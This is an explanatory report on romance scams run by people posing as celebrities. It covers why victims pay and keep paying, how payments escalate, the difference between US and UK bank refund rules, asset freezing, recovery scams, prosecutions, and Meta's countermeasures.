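A scammer posing as a celebrity has to explain why he is writing to the victim. According to AARP's podcast, Dianne asked herself, "why on earth would he want to talk to me?", and doubted the fake Reeves until he invited her to a video chat a few days later. The man on the screen seemed some distance away and the sound failed, but she thought she could tell it was Reeves. Anne's scammers had dealt with the question in advance through Pitt's "mother". Replying to a fan's public comment also helps explain the contact, since the fan appears to have started the conversation.

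Online contact can then speed up the attachment. CREST, a British research centre on security threats, describes relationships formed over the internet as vulnerable to "hyperpersonal" patterns, meaning unusually rapid and intense feelings of closeness and trust. People who know each other only through messages tend to form overly positive impressions. A fan can fill in the gaps from a film star's years of interviews and heroic roles, which give her plenty of material if she also tends to idealise partners.

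This explanation is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it on victims of celebrity impersonators. A test would need to compare fans who replied to an impostor with equally devoted fans who ignored one. Debi L. wasn't much of a Bob Dylan fan but still paid someone impersonating him, so strong attachment isn't necessary. A celebrity's attention may also appeal to people with no particular bond to the star, because it flatters them or offers the prospect of an adventure.

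### Why victims stay

Jean Booth's case, which the AP reported in July 2026, shows that someone can doubt a man exists and still send him money. "Donnie" posed as an American paratrooper rather than a celebrity. Booth was 43, younger than the stereotypical victim.

A scammer wrote to one victim on the dating site Match in January 2025. Her 24-year relationship had ended in divorce, she had just moved across the country, and she had lost her new government job in the federal cuts. His first message was "Good morning, beautiful", and no one had called her that in a long time. Over 237 days they exchanged 10,449 messages, or about 44 a day. She lost $90,000 without ever meeting him or speaking to him on the phone.

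One afternoon that August she sat in a Thai restaurant, waiting for news that he was about to land. Hours later he wrote that he couldn't get a ticket, was in danger and needed money. Fortune reported that she knew in the back of her mind that Donnie didn't exist, but also knew she would pay. "I'm at war with myself," she said. The Israeli newspaper Maariv reported that she got a tattoo in his honour and struggled to break off contact even after learning that his photographs were stolen.

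More information would not have been enough for Booth. Everyone in her life had been warning her for months. Ally Armeson, who runs the support organisation FightCybercrime.org and has worked with 880 victims, compares them to prisoners in a desert who can see the bars but think what lies outside looks worse. Leaving meant that Booth would give up 44 messages a day and go back to a life that had fallen apart that spring, partly because of the scammer.

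Commitment makes it harder for victims to stop sending money. *Love as Bait* (Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan, 2025), a review of 50 studies, found that scammers often begin with a small request to make larger ones easier. If someone who has already sent $50,000 stops, she has to accept that the money and the man are both gone. Sending another $2,000 lets her put that off and keep believing that he might arrive and pay her back.

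Scammers can also make a large request first and smaller ones later. A widow whose story appears on AARP's website refused to provide $20,000 to bail "Tony" out of a Philadelphia jail. When he complained about the food there and asked for small amounts, she sent them. The smaller requests may have seemed hard to refuse after the request for bail.

Promised meetings also keep victims hopeful. For *The Scammers Persuasive Techniques Model*, Whitty (2013) interviewed 20 people targeted by scammers and suggested that a "near-win" effect helps explain why they stay. Gamblers who just miss a jackpot often feel close to winning and keep playing. Similarly, a man who cancels hours before he was due to land can seem closer than one who never booked a flight. But repeated cancellations can also raise suspicion, as they did for Pickett with "Jon Bon Jovi".

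Victims can accept that a crime has taken place and still keep part of the belief. Buchanan and Whitty describe scammers who confess to the fraud and then claim to have really fallen in love with the victim. Some victims keep paying after the authorities have told them about the scam. Sorell and Whitty examine this situation, among others, in *Online romance scams and victimhood*, where they ask whether victims share responsibility for their losses.

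Victims may find it especially hard to let go when the scammer posed as a celebrity. *Romance Scams* describes a study in which most victims struggled to separate the criminal from the person he had pretended to be. Someone deceived by a fake Steve Burton can still see the real actor on television, whereas an invented paratrooper exists only in the messages.

Isolation and shame then make it hard for a victim to get help. If she has hidden the relationship, she has nobody to discuss her doubts with, and telling her family means admitting to the secrecy as well as the payments. If she has already argued with them about the relationship, she also has to admit they were right.

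### Harm beyond the money

In two surveys, Buchanan and Whitty asked a total of 470 scam victims to rate the distress the scam had caused them from 1 to 7. Those who had lost money averaged 5.7, and 40% chose the highest rating, "Very distressed over a long period". Those who hadn't lost any money averaged 3.6; many reported no distress, and a substantial number reported a lot.

People who lost more money tended to be more distressed, but the correlation was only moderate (about 0.4). Women reported more distress than men, whether or not they had lost money. Among people who had lost nothing, the lonelier ones were more distressed. Loneliness may therefore affect how distressing a scam is more than it affects who falls for one, though people rated their loneliness after the scam.

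Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan report that many victims find losing the relationship harder than losing the money. They list sleeplessness, hair loss and weight gain among the physical effects, and post-traumatic stress and suicidal thoughts in extreme cases. Booth thought about killing herself that August evening, and Armeson says many of the victims she has worked with have considered suicide. The retired teacher killed himself after paying to have a famous actress's supposed complaint dropped.

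*Mental health and psychosocial sequelae of fraud victimization*, a review of studies across age groups, reports that depression, anxiety, shame and a loss of trust also follow other kinds of fraud. Victims of romance scams have also lost the person they would normally turn to for comfort, whom Armeson described to the AP as "a ghost they can't even mourn".

Some scammers turn to threats when the money runs out. Helen Larn, a disabled British woman, sent about £167,000 over six years to a man she believed was in the US Air Force. Tech Times UK's *Disabled Mum Loses £167,000 After Six-Year Online Romance* (2026) reports that she used up her savings and went thousands of pounds into debt. The scammers then threatened to publish her intimate photographs, and eventually sent them to her daughter. As in Booth's case, they posed as a serviceman rather than a celebrity, but a fan who sends private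 pictures to someone posing as an actor runs the same risk.

The public can add to the harm. The mockery that got Anne's interview pulled from French television was extreme, but the attitude behind it is common. *Navigating Deception on Gay Dating Apps* (2026) cites research by Cross and Layt on gendered and moralising news coverage that tells "you the idiot" stories about romance fraud victims. Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan found that victims who confide in others often meet anger or reproach, which discourages them from going to the police. *The Mental Health Impacts of Internet Scams* attributes the low reporting of romance scams to embarrassment.

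The surveys found hardly any difference in personality between victims and other people using dating sites, so there is also little basis for ridiculing victims as unusually foolish. Someone who believes that only fools fall for celebrity impersonators has less reason to be careful. If she is scammed, she has more reason to tell nobody while she is still sending money.

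## How does the money leave, and can it be recovered?

Most fans who lose their savings to a celebrity impersonator send the money in several payments. Romance scam victims make 9.7 payments on average before they realise what is happening, according to UK Finance, the British banks' trade body. The first payments are often small, and each one can give the victim a reason to make the next.

### From a fan card to the house

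The pretexts in the known cases can be put in a rough order, though few victims hear all of them. A fan card or membership fee makes a good first request because stars do sell things to fans and the price is low. When the fan pays, she gets a card number or a warmer message, and the scammer learns that she will pay and knows how to read out a gift card code.

Next, the impersonator says he is rich but can't reach his money, perhaps because a bank has frozen his account. He asks the victim for a loan rather than a gift. Because he then owes her money, she has a financial reason to stay in touch as well as a romantic one.

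The divorce story explains why the celebrity's money is frozen and suggests when he will get it back. The scammer says that if the victim helps pay the lawyer, the court will release the money and he can repay her, so the new payment seems to protect what she has already sent. A medical bill adds urgency, and a victim who has already paid for a lawyer will find it hard to refuse to pay for surgery. Economists at the Kansas City Fed, a regional branch of the American central bank, list medical costs among the usual requests in romance scams, along with plane tickets, visas and help with financial hardship.

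The scammer can then blame a fire or flood for the missing repayment. By this point the fan may have no savings left and start to borrow. Debt increases the pressure on her, because she owes a payment every month and is counting on the star's money to make it.

The promise of a shared house comes last. The victim expects to live there, so selling her own home no longer looks like a loss to her, and it may also look like a way to clear the debts. Abigail Ruvalcaba agreed to sell her condo after this kind of promise. The FBI reports similar cases in cryptocurrency investment scams, where it stopped one victim from selling her house to invest $500,000 and another from taking out a loan to send $400,000.

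The table is an invented illustration. Carol has $40,000 in savings and owns a home worth $250,000 outright.

| Pretext | Payment | Source of the money | Total sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan card | $100 | Savings | $100 |
| Frozen account | $900 | Savings | $1,000 |
| Divorce lawyer | $4,000 | Savings | $5,000 |
| Hospital bill | $15,000 | Savings | $20,000 |
| Fire damage | $20,000 | Last of her savings | $40,000 |
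| More fire damage | $20,000 | Credit cards and a loan | $60,000 |
| House to share | $140,000 | Quick sale of her home for $200,000 | $200,000 |

Carol started with $290,000. After paying off her debts, she has $40,000 and nowhere to live. The scammer got $200,000, and whoever bought her home gained the other $50,000 by paying less than it was worth.

Simple arithmetic explains why she keeps paying. Suppose she has sent $60,000 when the "star" says a final $2,000 fee will unlock his account and promises to repay all $62,000. She believes she will get nothing back if she refuses. On money alone, the fee looks worth paying if she thinks the chance he is telling the truth is more than about 3%, because $2,000 is about 3% of $62,000. If a stranger asked to borrow $2,000 and offered to repay only that amount, she would need to be certain of repayment just to break even.

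So Carol could be 95% sure that the man is a fraud and still pay. Her mistake is in the remaining 5%, which is far too high for a film star who needs $2,000 from a fan. (The sum also works just as well for the next "final" fee, and the one after that.)

### Gift cards, wires and bitcoin

The means of payment matters because it largely determines how long anyone has to stop the money. The times below are approximate.

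| Means of payment | When it becomes hard to reverse | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Gift card | Minutes after the victim shares the code | Shop staff before the sale; the card company, if any balance is left |
| Payment app | Usually within minutes | The app or the victim's bank, before it sends the money |
| Bank wire | Often the same day, once the criminal empties the receiving account | The victim's bank before sending; the receiving bank while it still holds the money |
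| Cryptocurrency | Usually within an hour | The exchange or kiosk operator before sending; an exchange where the criminal tries to cash out |
| Cash | On handover or delivery | A bank teller; the carrier, if the cash is in the post |
| Personal cheque | Typically after a few days, once the money has cleared and gone | The victim's bank, if she cancels it in time |

No single payment method dominates romance scams. In the FBI's chart of the most common ways to pay in Confidence/Romance complaints, the shares are 31%, 25%, 21%, 15% and 8%. In investment fraud, one method accounts for 72%. The chart identifies the methods only by colour, and its text description lists them without their shares.

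Cryptocurrency was involved in 5,925 of the romance complaints the FBI received in 2025, about 26% of them, but those complaints accounted for 42% of the losses. The average loss was about $66,600 in complaints involving cryptocurrency and $31,000 in the others. Some victims buy cryptocurrency at a kiosk, a machine that takes cash and sends cryptocurrency to whatever address the customer enters. Across all crime types, kiosks featured in 13,460 complaints with losses of $389 million, and people aged 60 and over lost about two-thirds of that money.

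Kansas City Fed economists found that the most common group of payment methods in romance scams reported to the FTC in 2024 was cheques, cash, money orders and transfer firms such as Western Union, which made up 35% of reports with a loss. They suggest that transfer firms are popular because the supposed lover often lives or works overseas. However, bank transfers accounted for the most money lost.

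Across the main types of scam, the average loss was $44,000 by bank transfer and $30,000 in cryptocurrency, but only about $4,000 through payment apps and $3,000 by card, including gift cards. Carol's scam would fit that pattern if she had started with gift cards and ended with a wire, though averages don't show the order in which real victims paid. Bank payments also accounted for the largest total losses in the FTC's 2025 data on all fraud, followed by cryptocurrency, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*.

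### Why an American bank can refuse

The main American protection for consumers' electronic payments is the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, which regulators apply through Regulation E. If a thief gets a customer's password and empties her account, the act limits her loss to $50 if she reports it within two business days and $500 if she reports it within 60 days, according to PolicyRisk.

Carol gets no such protection, because she sent the money herself. This makes it an authorised payment, which is one the account holder makes willingly, even if deceived. Rust (2026) wrote in *Statement for the Record*, a submission to Congress from the Consumer Federation of America, that victims of these payments get money back only when the provider chooses to give it.

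Banks argue that they can detect unauthorised access to an account but not the deception of a customer. McDade (2026) told a House hearing in March that "scams are fundamentally different" from other fraud, because criminals manipulate victims into authorising the payments and banks have to carry out authorised payments. This argument has some merit. A bank can't read a customer's WhatsApp messages, and a woman in love may insist on the transfer. But her bank can see a retired customer wiring $20,000 to someone she has never paid before, and the receiving bank can see strangers' money arriving in an account and leaving within hours. Anne is making a similar argument against her banks in France.

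Wires have weaker protection than other electronic payments. Courts and regulators have historically treated them as outside Regulation E, according to Cozen O'Connor's *Second Circuit Decision Pending on Whether Reg E Applies* (2026). Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted, applies instead. A dispute over a wire the customer never authorised depends on whether the bank had commercially reasonable security procedures and followed them in good faith, according to Mayer Brown's *Second Circuit Poised to Rule on What Law Applies to Consumer Wire* (2025).

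New York's attorney general, Letitia James, is challenging that view in a case against Citibank. She argues that the 1978 act covers at least part of a wire that a consumer orders online. *Citi Tells 2nd Circ. EFTA Exempts Wire Transfers 'End-To-End'* (Perera, 2026) reports that appeal judges seemed receptive to Citibank at a hearing on 6 April 2026. They had not ruled by 4 May, and there is no sign of a ruling since. Because the case concerns unauthorised wires, a win for James would probably not help a fan who ordered the wire herself.

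Romance scam victims who sue on their own can also lose. In June 2026 a federal judge in New York threw out a Texas man's claim that Citibank had ignored warning signs while scammers took nearly $4 million from his family trusts. Law360's *Citibank Defeats Texas Man's $20M NFT Romance Scam Suit* reports that he had fallen for a social media romance scam involving NFTs (digital collectibles).

James's other case, against the company behind Zelle, is more relevant to authorised payments. Abigail's family said Zelle was one of the ways she paid. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had sued the company and three of the banks that own it, but dropped the case in March 2025. James then sued under state law. On 20 July 2026 a judge let most of her claims go ahead, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *New York Court Refuses to Dismiss Attorney General's Sweeping Fraud Case* (2026).

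James alleges that Zelle's operator knew criminals were exploiting the service, but marketed it as safe and failed to add available safeguards. Her theory would hold the operator responsible for its own design and advertising, so it doesn't depend on whether the victim authorised the payment. The judge had to assume at this stage that her factual allegations were true, and the ruling doesn't find that Zelle broke the law.

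Insurance Journal's *Judge Says Zelle Must Face New York AG's Suit Over 'Rampant' Fraud* (2026) reports that the alleged thefts total more than $1 billion and that Zelle will appeal. Zelle's operator says fraud and scams make up only 0.02% of transactions, according to Payment Expert's *Zelle's $1bn fraud lawsuit proceeds* (2026). Even at that low rate, a billion payments would include 200,000 cases of fraud or scams.

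### Britain's refund rule

Since October 2024, British banks and payment firms have had to refund most victims of "authorised push payment" scams, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending a bank transfer. The rule replaced a voluntary code and makes the sending and receiving firms share the cost, as Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) explains. The receiving bank therefore loses money when it lets a criminal use one of its accounts.

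The rule allows a £100 excess, which the victim pays, and caps refunds at £85,000. The regulator had originally proposed a cap of £415,000 but cut it after the industry objected, according to The Paypers' *Lenders reimburse GBP 173 million in APP fraud claims under new regime*. Credit Connect's *£66m returned to APP scam victims* (2025) adds that banks may choose to pay more than the cap, that they can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, and that both accounts must be in the UK. The rule does not cover gift cards, cash or cryptocurrency payments.

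If Carol had lived in Britain and sent all £200,000 by transfer between UK accounts, her bank would have had to repay at most £85,000 for a single claim. If she had used gift cards for the first two payments and cryptocurrency for the last, she could have claimed only for the remaining £59,000 and might have got nearly all of it back. American law would have given her no general right to a refund in either case.

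Between 7 October 2024 and 31 March 2026, firms returned £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in eligible cases, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). People made about 438,300 claims, of which 301,500 were eligible. Firms closed 82% of claims within five business days and rejected 3% because the customer had not taken enough care.

Most of those claims were much smaller than Carol's. The average eligible loss was about £1,200, according to the regulator's figures, so the cap would not have affected most victims. Someone who has paid a celebrity impersonator for a year is much more likely to reach the cap.

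The consultancy Frontier Economics independently reviewed the rule's first year and estimated that the rule had reduced losses by £73 million a year and prevented nearly 35,000 scams, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*. Refunds rose from 54% to 65% of all claims, including those the rule doesn't cover, and reached 97% of eligible claims. Firms with the worst records before the rule improved most, which suggests that having to pay refunds gave them a reason to act.

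The review is weakest on the kinds of scams this report covers. Frontier Economics' *Independent APP scams evaluation final report presentation* warns that it can't draw conclusions about long-running scams because victims take time to report them. UK Finance raises the same problem and says the review undercounts romance scams, among other types. Criminals may also have switched to cryptocurrency or foreign accounts, which data on transfers within the UK wouldn't show.

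People often object that refunds will make customers less careful. The regulator sees no sign of this, citing the low number of claims that firms reject for carelessness. That evidence is weak because the standard is gross negligence, which is hard to meet, so firms might reject few claims even if customers had become less careful. The estimated fall in the number of scams is better evidence.

### What Congress might change

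American lawmakers considered a similar approach in a 2024 bill, which would have protected consumers who were "defrauded into initiating a transfer", split the cost between the two banks and covered wire transfers, according to a summary by the House Financial Services Committee Democrats (2024). The National Consumer Law Center (2025), an advocacy group, still recommends protecting consumers who are defrauded in this way.

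An amendment drafted on 18 June 2026 would make a bank show that a disputed transfer was authorised or "not fraudulently induced" (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It also provides for shared liability. There is no sign that it has become law.

Bills that would give banks more power have made more progress than bills that would give them more liability. On 30 June the House Financial Services Committee advanced a package that would give banks more freedom to fight payment fraud, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Gain New Fraud Tools as House Panel Advances Payments Bills*. A bill by Representative Young Kim, described in FindKnowDo's *Bill Would Permit Banks to Hold Funds From Suspected Fraudulent Deposits*, would let a receiving bank hold a cheque or incoming wire if it reasonably suspects fraud. A hold could help a victim who realises her mistake the next day, but the bill wouldn't entitle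 her to a refund.

Two other bills would create a federal task force on payment scams and require agencies to report to Congress, according to the Consumer Bankers Association's *CBA Recognizes Over 60 Lawmakers as Fraud Fighters*. Legis1's *House Subcommittee Tackles Financial Fraud Hearing With Three Bills on Deck* reports that Representative Andy Barr, who was steering three fraud bills through a subcommittee, explicitly rejected making banks liable for more authorised payments. None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. Any bill this Congress hasn't passed when it ends in January 2027 will lapse.

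### Freezing the money

An American victim with no right to a refund has the best chance of recovering the money by getting it frozen before it is transferred again. IC3 has had a Recovery Asset Team to help with this since 2018. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* describes how the process works within the United States.

The victim asks her own bank to recall the transfer and provide a "hold harmless" letter or letter of indemnity, which protects the receiving bank against claims if it returns the money. She also files a complaint with IC3 that includes the account details. If the case meets the team's criteria, staff alert a contact at the receiving bank and ask for a freeze. If the money has already left the first account, they can also follow it to a second.

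In 2025 the team handled 3,900 incidents and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake, or 58%. The rate was 61% for transfers within the United States, and the figures for transfers abroad work out to about 52%.

Those high rates come from a small and unusual group of cases. The frozen money equals about 3% of all losses reported to IC3 that year, and the average incident involved nearly $300,000, over seven times the average romance scam loss. After money is frozen, a bank or court may still have to decide whose it is before returning it, especially if several victims paid into the same account.

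Romance scam victims seem to benefit very little from the team's work. The team handled 642 incidents in which people aged 60 and over lost $65.4 million, and it froze about half of that. The three most common crime types were tech support and account takeover scams, business email compromise, and investment fraud. Investment fraud ranked third with 64 incidents, so romance scams can't have accounted for more than that, although people in this age group filed 10,188 romance complaints.

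The most likely reason is delay. A company that pays a fake invoice may find out when the real supplier complains. In August 2025, two homebuyers wired $449,000 to a criminal posing as their lawyers. After they complained to IC3, the receiving bank confirmed it still held the full amount. A fan who discovers the truth after a year has probably lost nearly everything she sent.

Reporting can still be worthwhile, because the last payment may be the largest. If Carol went to her bank the day after wiring the $140,000, she might recover most of it, even though the first $60,000 had gone months earlier.

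### When the "FBI" calls back

A recovery scam is a second fraud in which someone offers, for a fee, to get back money lost in the first. Past victims are good targets because they have shown they will pay, and they badly want the money back. The offer also resembles the "final fee" that Carol calculated was worth paying. Honest lawyers charge fees too, so the request doesn't necessarily look suspicious.

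IC3 counted 10,516 complaints about recovery scams in 2025, with losses of $1.4 billion. People aged 60 and over filed 2,529 of them and reported $540.5 million in losses. These figures appear in the cryptocurrency section of the FBI's report, so they may leave out recovery scams that didn't involve cryptocurrency. The average loss of about $133,000 per complaint looks far too high for a recovery fee. The FBI notes that the losses may include money from the original scam, so the amount the recovery scammers took is unknown.

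On 20 July 2026 the FBI updated its warning about criminals who impersonate its staff. In one version of the scam, a victim realises that something is wrong and tells the scammers she will report them to the FBI. Knowing this, they pose as an FBI agent on Facebook Messenger and send her a link, supposedly to update her IC3 complaint. The link may carry malicious code or collect more of her financial details.

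The other version starts with an AI-generated video on social media, in which a senior FBI leader appears to encourage people to file complaints. The video leads to a copy of the IC3 website with a single short form that asks for a name, phone number, email address, type of scam and estimated loss. The victim gets a reference number and a promise that someone will be in touch. The form doesn't ask for the payment details an investigator would need to trace the money, but it gives criminals a list of people who have already lost money to scams and how much they lost.

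The FBI says IC3 has no social media accounts, never contacts people directly and never asks for payment to recover money. But an agent from a local field office may contact someone who has filed a real complaint, so an unexpected call isn't proof of fraud. The safest response is to hang up and call the field office on a number from the FBI's website.

### Debt and suspicion

A victim who borrowed money to pay a scammer still owes it, because the lender did nothing wrong. Leslie Pickett nearly lost her house to debt, and Abigail's daughter expected her mother to file for bankruptcy. Bankruptcy can clear much credit card debt, but it can stay on an American's credit record for up to ten years. Withdrawals from many retirement accounts are taxable even if a scammer ends up with the money. The FBI says its agents stopped one victim of an investment scam from cashing out $750,000 of his retirement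 savings.

Some victims also receive stolen money and pass it on. The FBI's definition of Confidence/Romance fraud includes tricking someone into laundering money for the criminal. A scammer posing as a star might tell a fan that his manager is repaying her, then ask her to forward part of the money to someone else. The payment makes him seem honest, but it may have come from another victim.

In March 2025 a Missouri homebuyer sent more than $1.3 million to a fraudulent account after receiving a fake email from a "title company". IC3's team got the account frozen and found that its owner was also a scam victim, whom criminals had told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. A bank can't easily tell whether the owner of such an account is a criminal or has been deceived. The bank may freeze or close the account, and police may want to question the owner. American money laundering charges generally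 depend on what the person knew, so a fan who was deceived into forwarding money has a defence, but it becomes much weaker if she continues after her bank or the police have warned her.

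## Who runs these scams, and what has been done to stop them?

Prosecutions over celebrity impersonation scams seem to be rare. The table lists three, along with a romance scam tied to Ghana that used AI-driven video but involved no known celebrity.

| Defendants or suspects | Persona | Money | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people in Spain | Brad Pitt | €325,000 from two women | Arrests, September 2024 |
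| Daejon Love and Taylor Chan, US | A San Francisco 49ers player and his financial adviser | About $1.3 million from 26 people | Charges, August 2026 |
| Simon Sankin, US | The actor Tyler Hynes | $100,000 from one woman | Arrest warrant and extradition, reported October 2026 |
| Jamal and Kamal Abubakari, Ghana, and Amanda Joy Opoku-Boachie, US | Various invented people | Over $9 million from more than 130 people | Guilty pleas, October 2026 |

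Only the Abubakari brothers and Opoku-Boachie have admitted a crime. The claims below about Sankin, Love, Chan and the Spanish suspects are allegations by police or prosecutors.

### Alone or in small groups

WSB-TV's *Man accused of impersonating ‘Letterkenny’ actor, stealing $100K from Georgia woman* (2026) reports that Sankin, of Lake Worth, Florida, allegedly posed as the actor Tyler Hynes and told an elderly woman that he loved her and wanted to marry her. According to the warrant, he persuaded her "over months of talking" to send money for the wedding. The case is much like Abigail Ruvalcaba's, except that this suspect lived one state away from the victim. The warrant accuses Sankin of doing the impersonation himself, not just receiving money for an impostor overseas.

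Love, 35, allegedly invented a football career for himself rather than impersonating a real player. *Man Posing As San Francisco 49er Charged* (2026), from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Oregon, describes the charges. According to that account, Love met most of the women through dating apps, told many of them he wanted to build a future together, and then offered them investments that didn't exist. Chan, 18, posed as his financial adviser, and Love showed the women screenshots of Chan's messages urging him to invest. The two men also held three-way FaceTime calls to show off invented gains. If a woman had no cash, Love sometimes told her to take out a personal loan. He blocked women when they ran out of money or asked too many questions.

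(Prosecutors date the scheme by both men from February 2022, when Chan would have been 13 or 14. He may well have joined later.)

According to an FBI affidavit that Fortune (2026) describes, Love filmed himself apparently signing an NFL contract. The league and the team told investigators that he had never worked for either of them. *More than $1.3 million romance scam leads to arrest* (Price, 2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, some of the women looked him up, but search results and AI tools sometimes repeated his story because they drew on his own posts. This claim isn't in the prosecutors' press release, so it may come from the court papers, and the site that published the article is not a strong source. If the claim is right, AI helped Love without anyone making a deepfake. The team's official player list would have been a better check than a search engine.

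Love also met women in person, so the FBI's advice never to pay someone known only online would not have protected those women, though it would have protected most of the fans described so far.

The Spanish group was larger. *Women lose $360K after scammers pose as Brad Pitt* (Guy, 2024) reported that the Guardia Civil, one of Spain's national police forces, arrested five people and investigated ten more in an operation across eight provinces. The suspects found both women through a Brad Pitt fan site. Police say the suspects studied the women's social media accounts and concluded that both were depressed and lacked affection. They allegedly opened bank accounts with forged identity documents and paid other people a small fee to pass money through their own accounts.

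Officers also found a diary of the phrases the group used on its victims, according to Fortune. Neither account of the arrests mentions AI, and a notebook of phrases that work does some of what scammers elsewhere now get from a chatbot. Police recovered €85,000, or 26% of the money. (The €352,000 in Fortune's headline swaps two digits. The women lost €175,000 and €150,000.)

### Ghana and Ohio

The Abubakari brothers, 22-year-old twins, and Opoku-Boachie, a 53-year-old from Hawaii, belonged to a much bigger operation. Money Talks News' *Romance Scammers Stole $9M From Elderly to Buy Jewels, Lamborghini* (2026) carries a USA TODAY report that they pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud. Victims in 25 American states, Germany and Austria lost about $70,000 each on average. The scammers pretended to need money for medical emergencies, investments and travel to see the victim.

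In some cases the group used AI-driven video to interact with victims under a false identity. This detail comes from court documents in a case that ended in guilty pleas, so it is better evidence than a victim's suspicion, though a plea doesn't confirm every detail. USA TODAY doesn't report how many victims saw such video or what software the group used.

The brothers pleaded guilty on 13 October and Opoku-Boachie a week later. allAfrica's *Ghanaian Twins, American Face 20-Year Jail Term Over $9m Romance Fraud* (2026) gives their sentencing dates as 9 and 10 February 2027.

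The victims wired money to accounts that other members of the conspiracy controlled, and part of it went on to Ghana. Related cases in the same Ohio court give some idea of who handles the money in the United States. In *Ghanaian Nationals Indicted for Romance Fraud Scams*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Ohio counted nine defendants who had received a total of about 50 years in prison, but its list has only eight names because one man appears twice. Six lived in Ohio and one in Tennessee, and prosecutors describe the eighth only as a citizen of Ghana. Seven admitted conspiring to commit fraud and launder money, and received between 51 and 108 months. The man from Tennessee admitted obstruction of justice and received a year.

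Prosecutors don't say who wrote to the victims and who moved the money. But the Ohio addresses make sense if the network needed American bank accounts, since a retired woman in Michigan and her bank are both less likely to hesitate over a wire to Columbus than one to Accra.

Prosecutors have charged Frederick Kumi, known as Abu Trica, in the same court. Police arrested him in Ghana in December 2025. In *Ghanaian National Charged with Running Romance Scams That Took Over $8 Million*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Ohio alleges that his network used AI software to assume false identities. He had not been tried when prosecutors listed the related cases in May 2026.

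These cases give a lopsided picture of who runs romance scams, because police mostly catch the people they can reach. Investigators traced suspects in the cases of Anne and Leslie Pickett, but no arrests are known. Some of the people typing messages in scam compounds are victims of trafficking. The cases do show that one or two people can allegedly run a profitable celebrity impersonation scam from inside the United States, and that a large network abroad still depends on accounts close to its victims. Banks and police can intervene at those accounts even when the impostor is out of reach.

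On 13 October 2026, Meta announced in *Leading Tech Companies Join Global Law Enforcement in Major Crackdown* (2026) that 15 technology companies and police from ten countries had acted against scam networks in West Africa. Meta called the operation the largest of its kind.

### Where the scammers find people

Social media was where the scam began for nearly 60% of the romance scam victims who reported a loss in 2025, according to the FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026). They lost $298 million, only about a fifth of the $1.48 billion the agency gives for all romance scams. The 60% figure excludes reports that don't name a contact method, which may explain much of the gap between their share of victims and their share of losses.

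Losses from all types of scams that began on social media reached $2.1 billion, about eight times the 2020 figure. Facebook accounted for the largest share, with WhatsApp and Instagram a distant second and third. Meta owns all three. The FTC doesn't adjust for the number of users, so Facebook might rank first even if it were no riskier per hour of use than other platforms.

The scammer who posed as Brad Pitt in Spain chose victims by reading their profiles, and Americans have described similar tactics to the FTC. The agency advises people to limit who can see their posts and contacts. That should make it harder for scammers to research them, though it does little to protect fans who comment on an actor's public page.

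### Matching faces

Meta's main technical defence against celebrity impersonation is facial recognition. When its systems flag an ad featuring a public figure as a possible scam, they compare the face in the ad with the profile pictures on that person's real Facebook and Instagram accounts. If the faces match and Meta judges the ad to be a scam, it blocks the ad. Meta also checks suspicious accounts by comparing their profile pictures with the celebrity's.

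Meta's *Testing New Ways to Combat Scams and Help Restore Access* (2024) announced the test on ads in October 2024, when the company was still exploring the same check for impostor accounts. According to ABC7, Abigail began receiving the fake Burton's videos on Messenger that month. In September 2025, Meta extended the account checks to Britain, the EU and South Korea, and said the system was protecting nearly 500,000 public figures.

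Meta says that face matching more than doubled the number of celebrity scam ads it caught in testing, and that users' reports of such ads fell by 22% relative to the number of ads shown in the first half of 2025. The fall is encouraging but hard to interpret. Meta had introduced several measures at once, and people report only the scams they recognise, so more convincing deepfakes would also reduce reports.

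The system is less useful against relationship scams, where the scammer's account may not show the celebrity's face. The first account to contact Anne claimed to belong to Pitt's mother, whose face is unlikely to be among the half million. A scammer posing as a manager can use any photograph. Deleting the Instagram profile used to contact a fan also comes too late if she has already moved to WhatsApp or Telegram.

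People who aren't famous get less help than celebrities. The Associated Press found 177 Facebook accounts that used Hunter Bigham's photographs under variations of the false name "Henry Clerk". FRONTLINE reports that platforms have largely rejected his requests to remove fake profiles and that his complaints to the FBI have produced no results.

Meta's AI now also checks for misleading biographies and fake fan sentiment around an account, according to PPC Land, and Messenger warns users about suspicious accounts. Dataconomy (2026) reports that in 2025 the company removed 159 million scam ads and 10.9 million Facebook and Instagram accounts linked to scam centres. In September 2026, Digital Journal's *Meta acts against 3.7 mn scammers' accounts with Singapore police help* (2026) reported further action. These figures measure Meta's effort, but nobody outside the company knows how many such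 accounts it missed or how many scammers quickly returned under new names.

Meta has also sued advertisers over these scams. Engadget's *Meta sues advertisers in Brazil and China over 'celeb bait' scams* notes that the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, has criticised the company for doing too little about these ads. In its own account of suing advertisers, Meta says it also took steps such as suspending their payment methods and blocking their websites.

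Verification marks, which are meant to show which account is real, can mislead. gen-ai.news' *Nobody is safe from celebrity AI deepfakes* (2026), apparently a summary of a report in The Verge, describes a fake Instagram account for the actress Mia Goth that had a blue tick and more than a million followers. Even a genuine tick protects fans less than it seems to, because impostors find them in the comments under the real star's posts.

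### Does Meta profit from the scams?

In November 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters published figures from Meta's internal documents in an article now on the Pulitzer Prizes page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Late in 2024 Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Staff estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day.

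Meta banned an advertiser only if its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. Below that level, it charged suspected scammers more to advertise, so an advertiser with a 90% chance of being a fraud could stay by paying the higher price. In a document from November 2024, Meta put its income from the legally riskiest scam ads, including those that falsely claim to represent a public figure, at $3.5 billion every six months. It expected any regulatory settlement to cost less than that.

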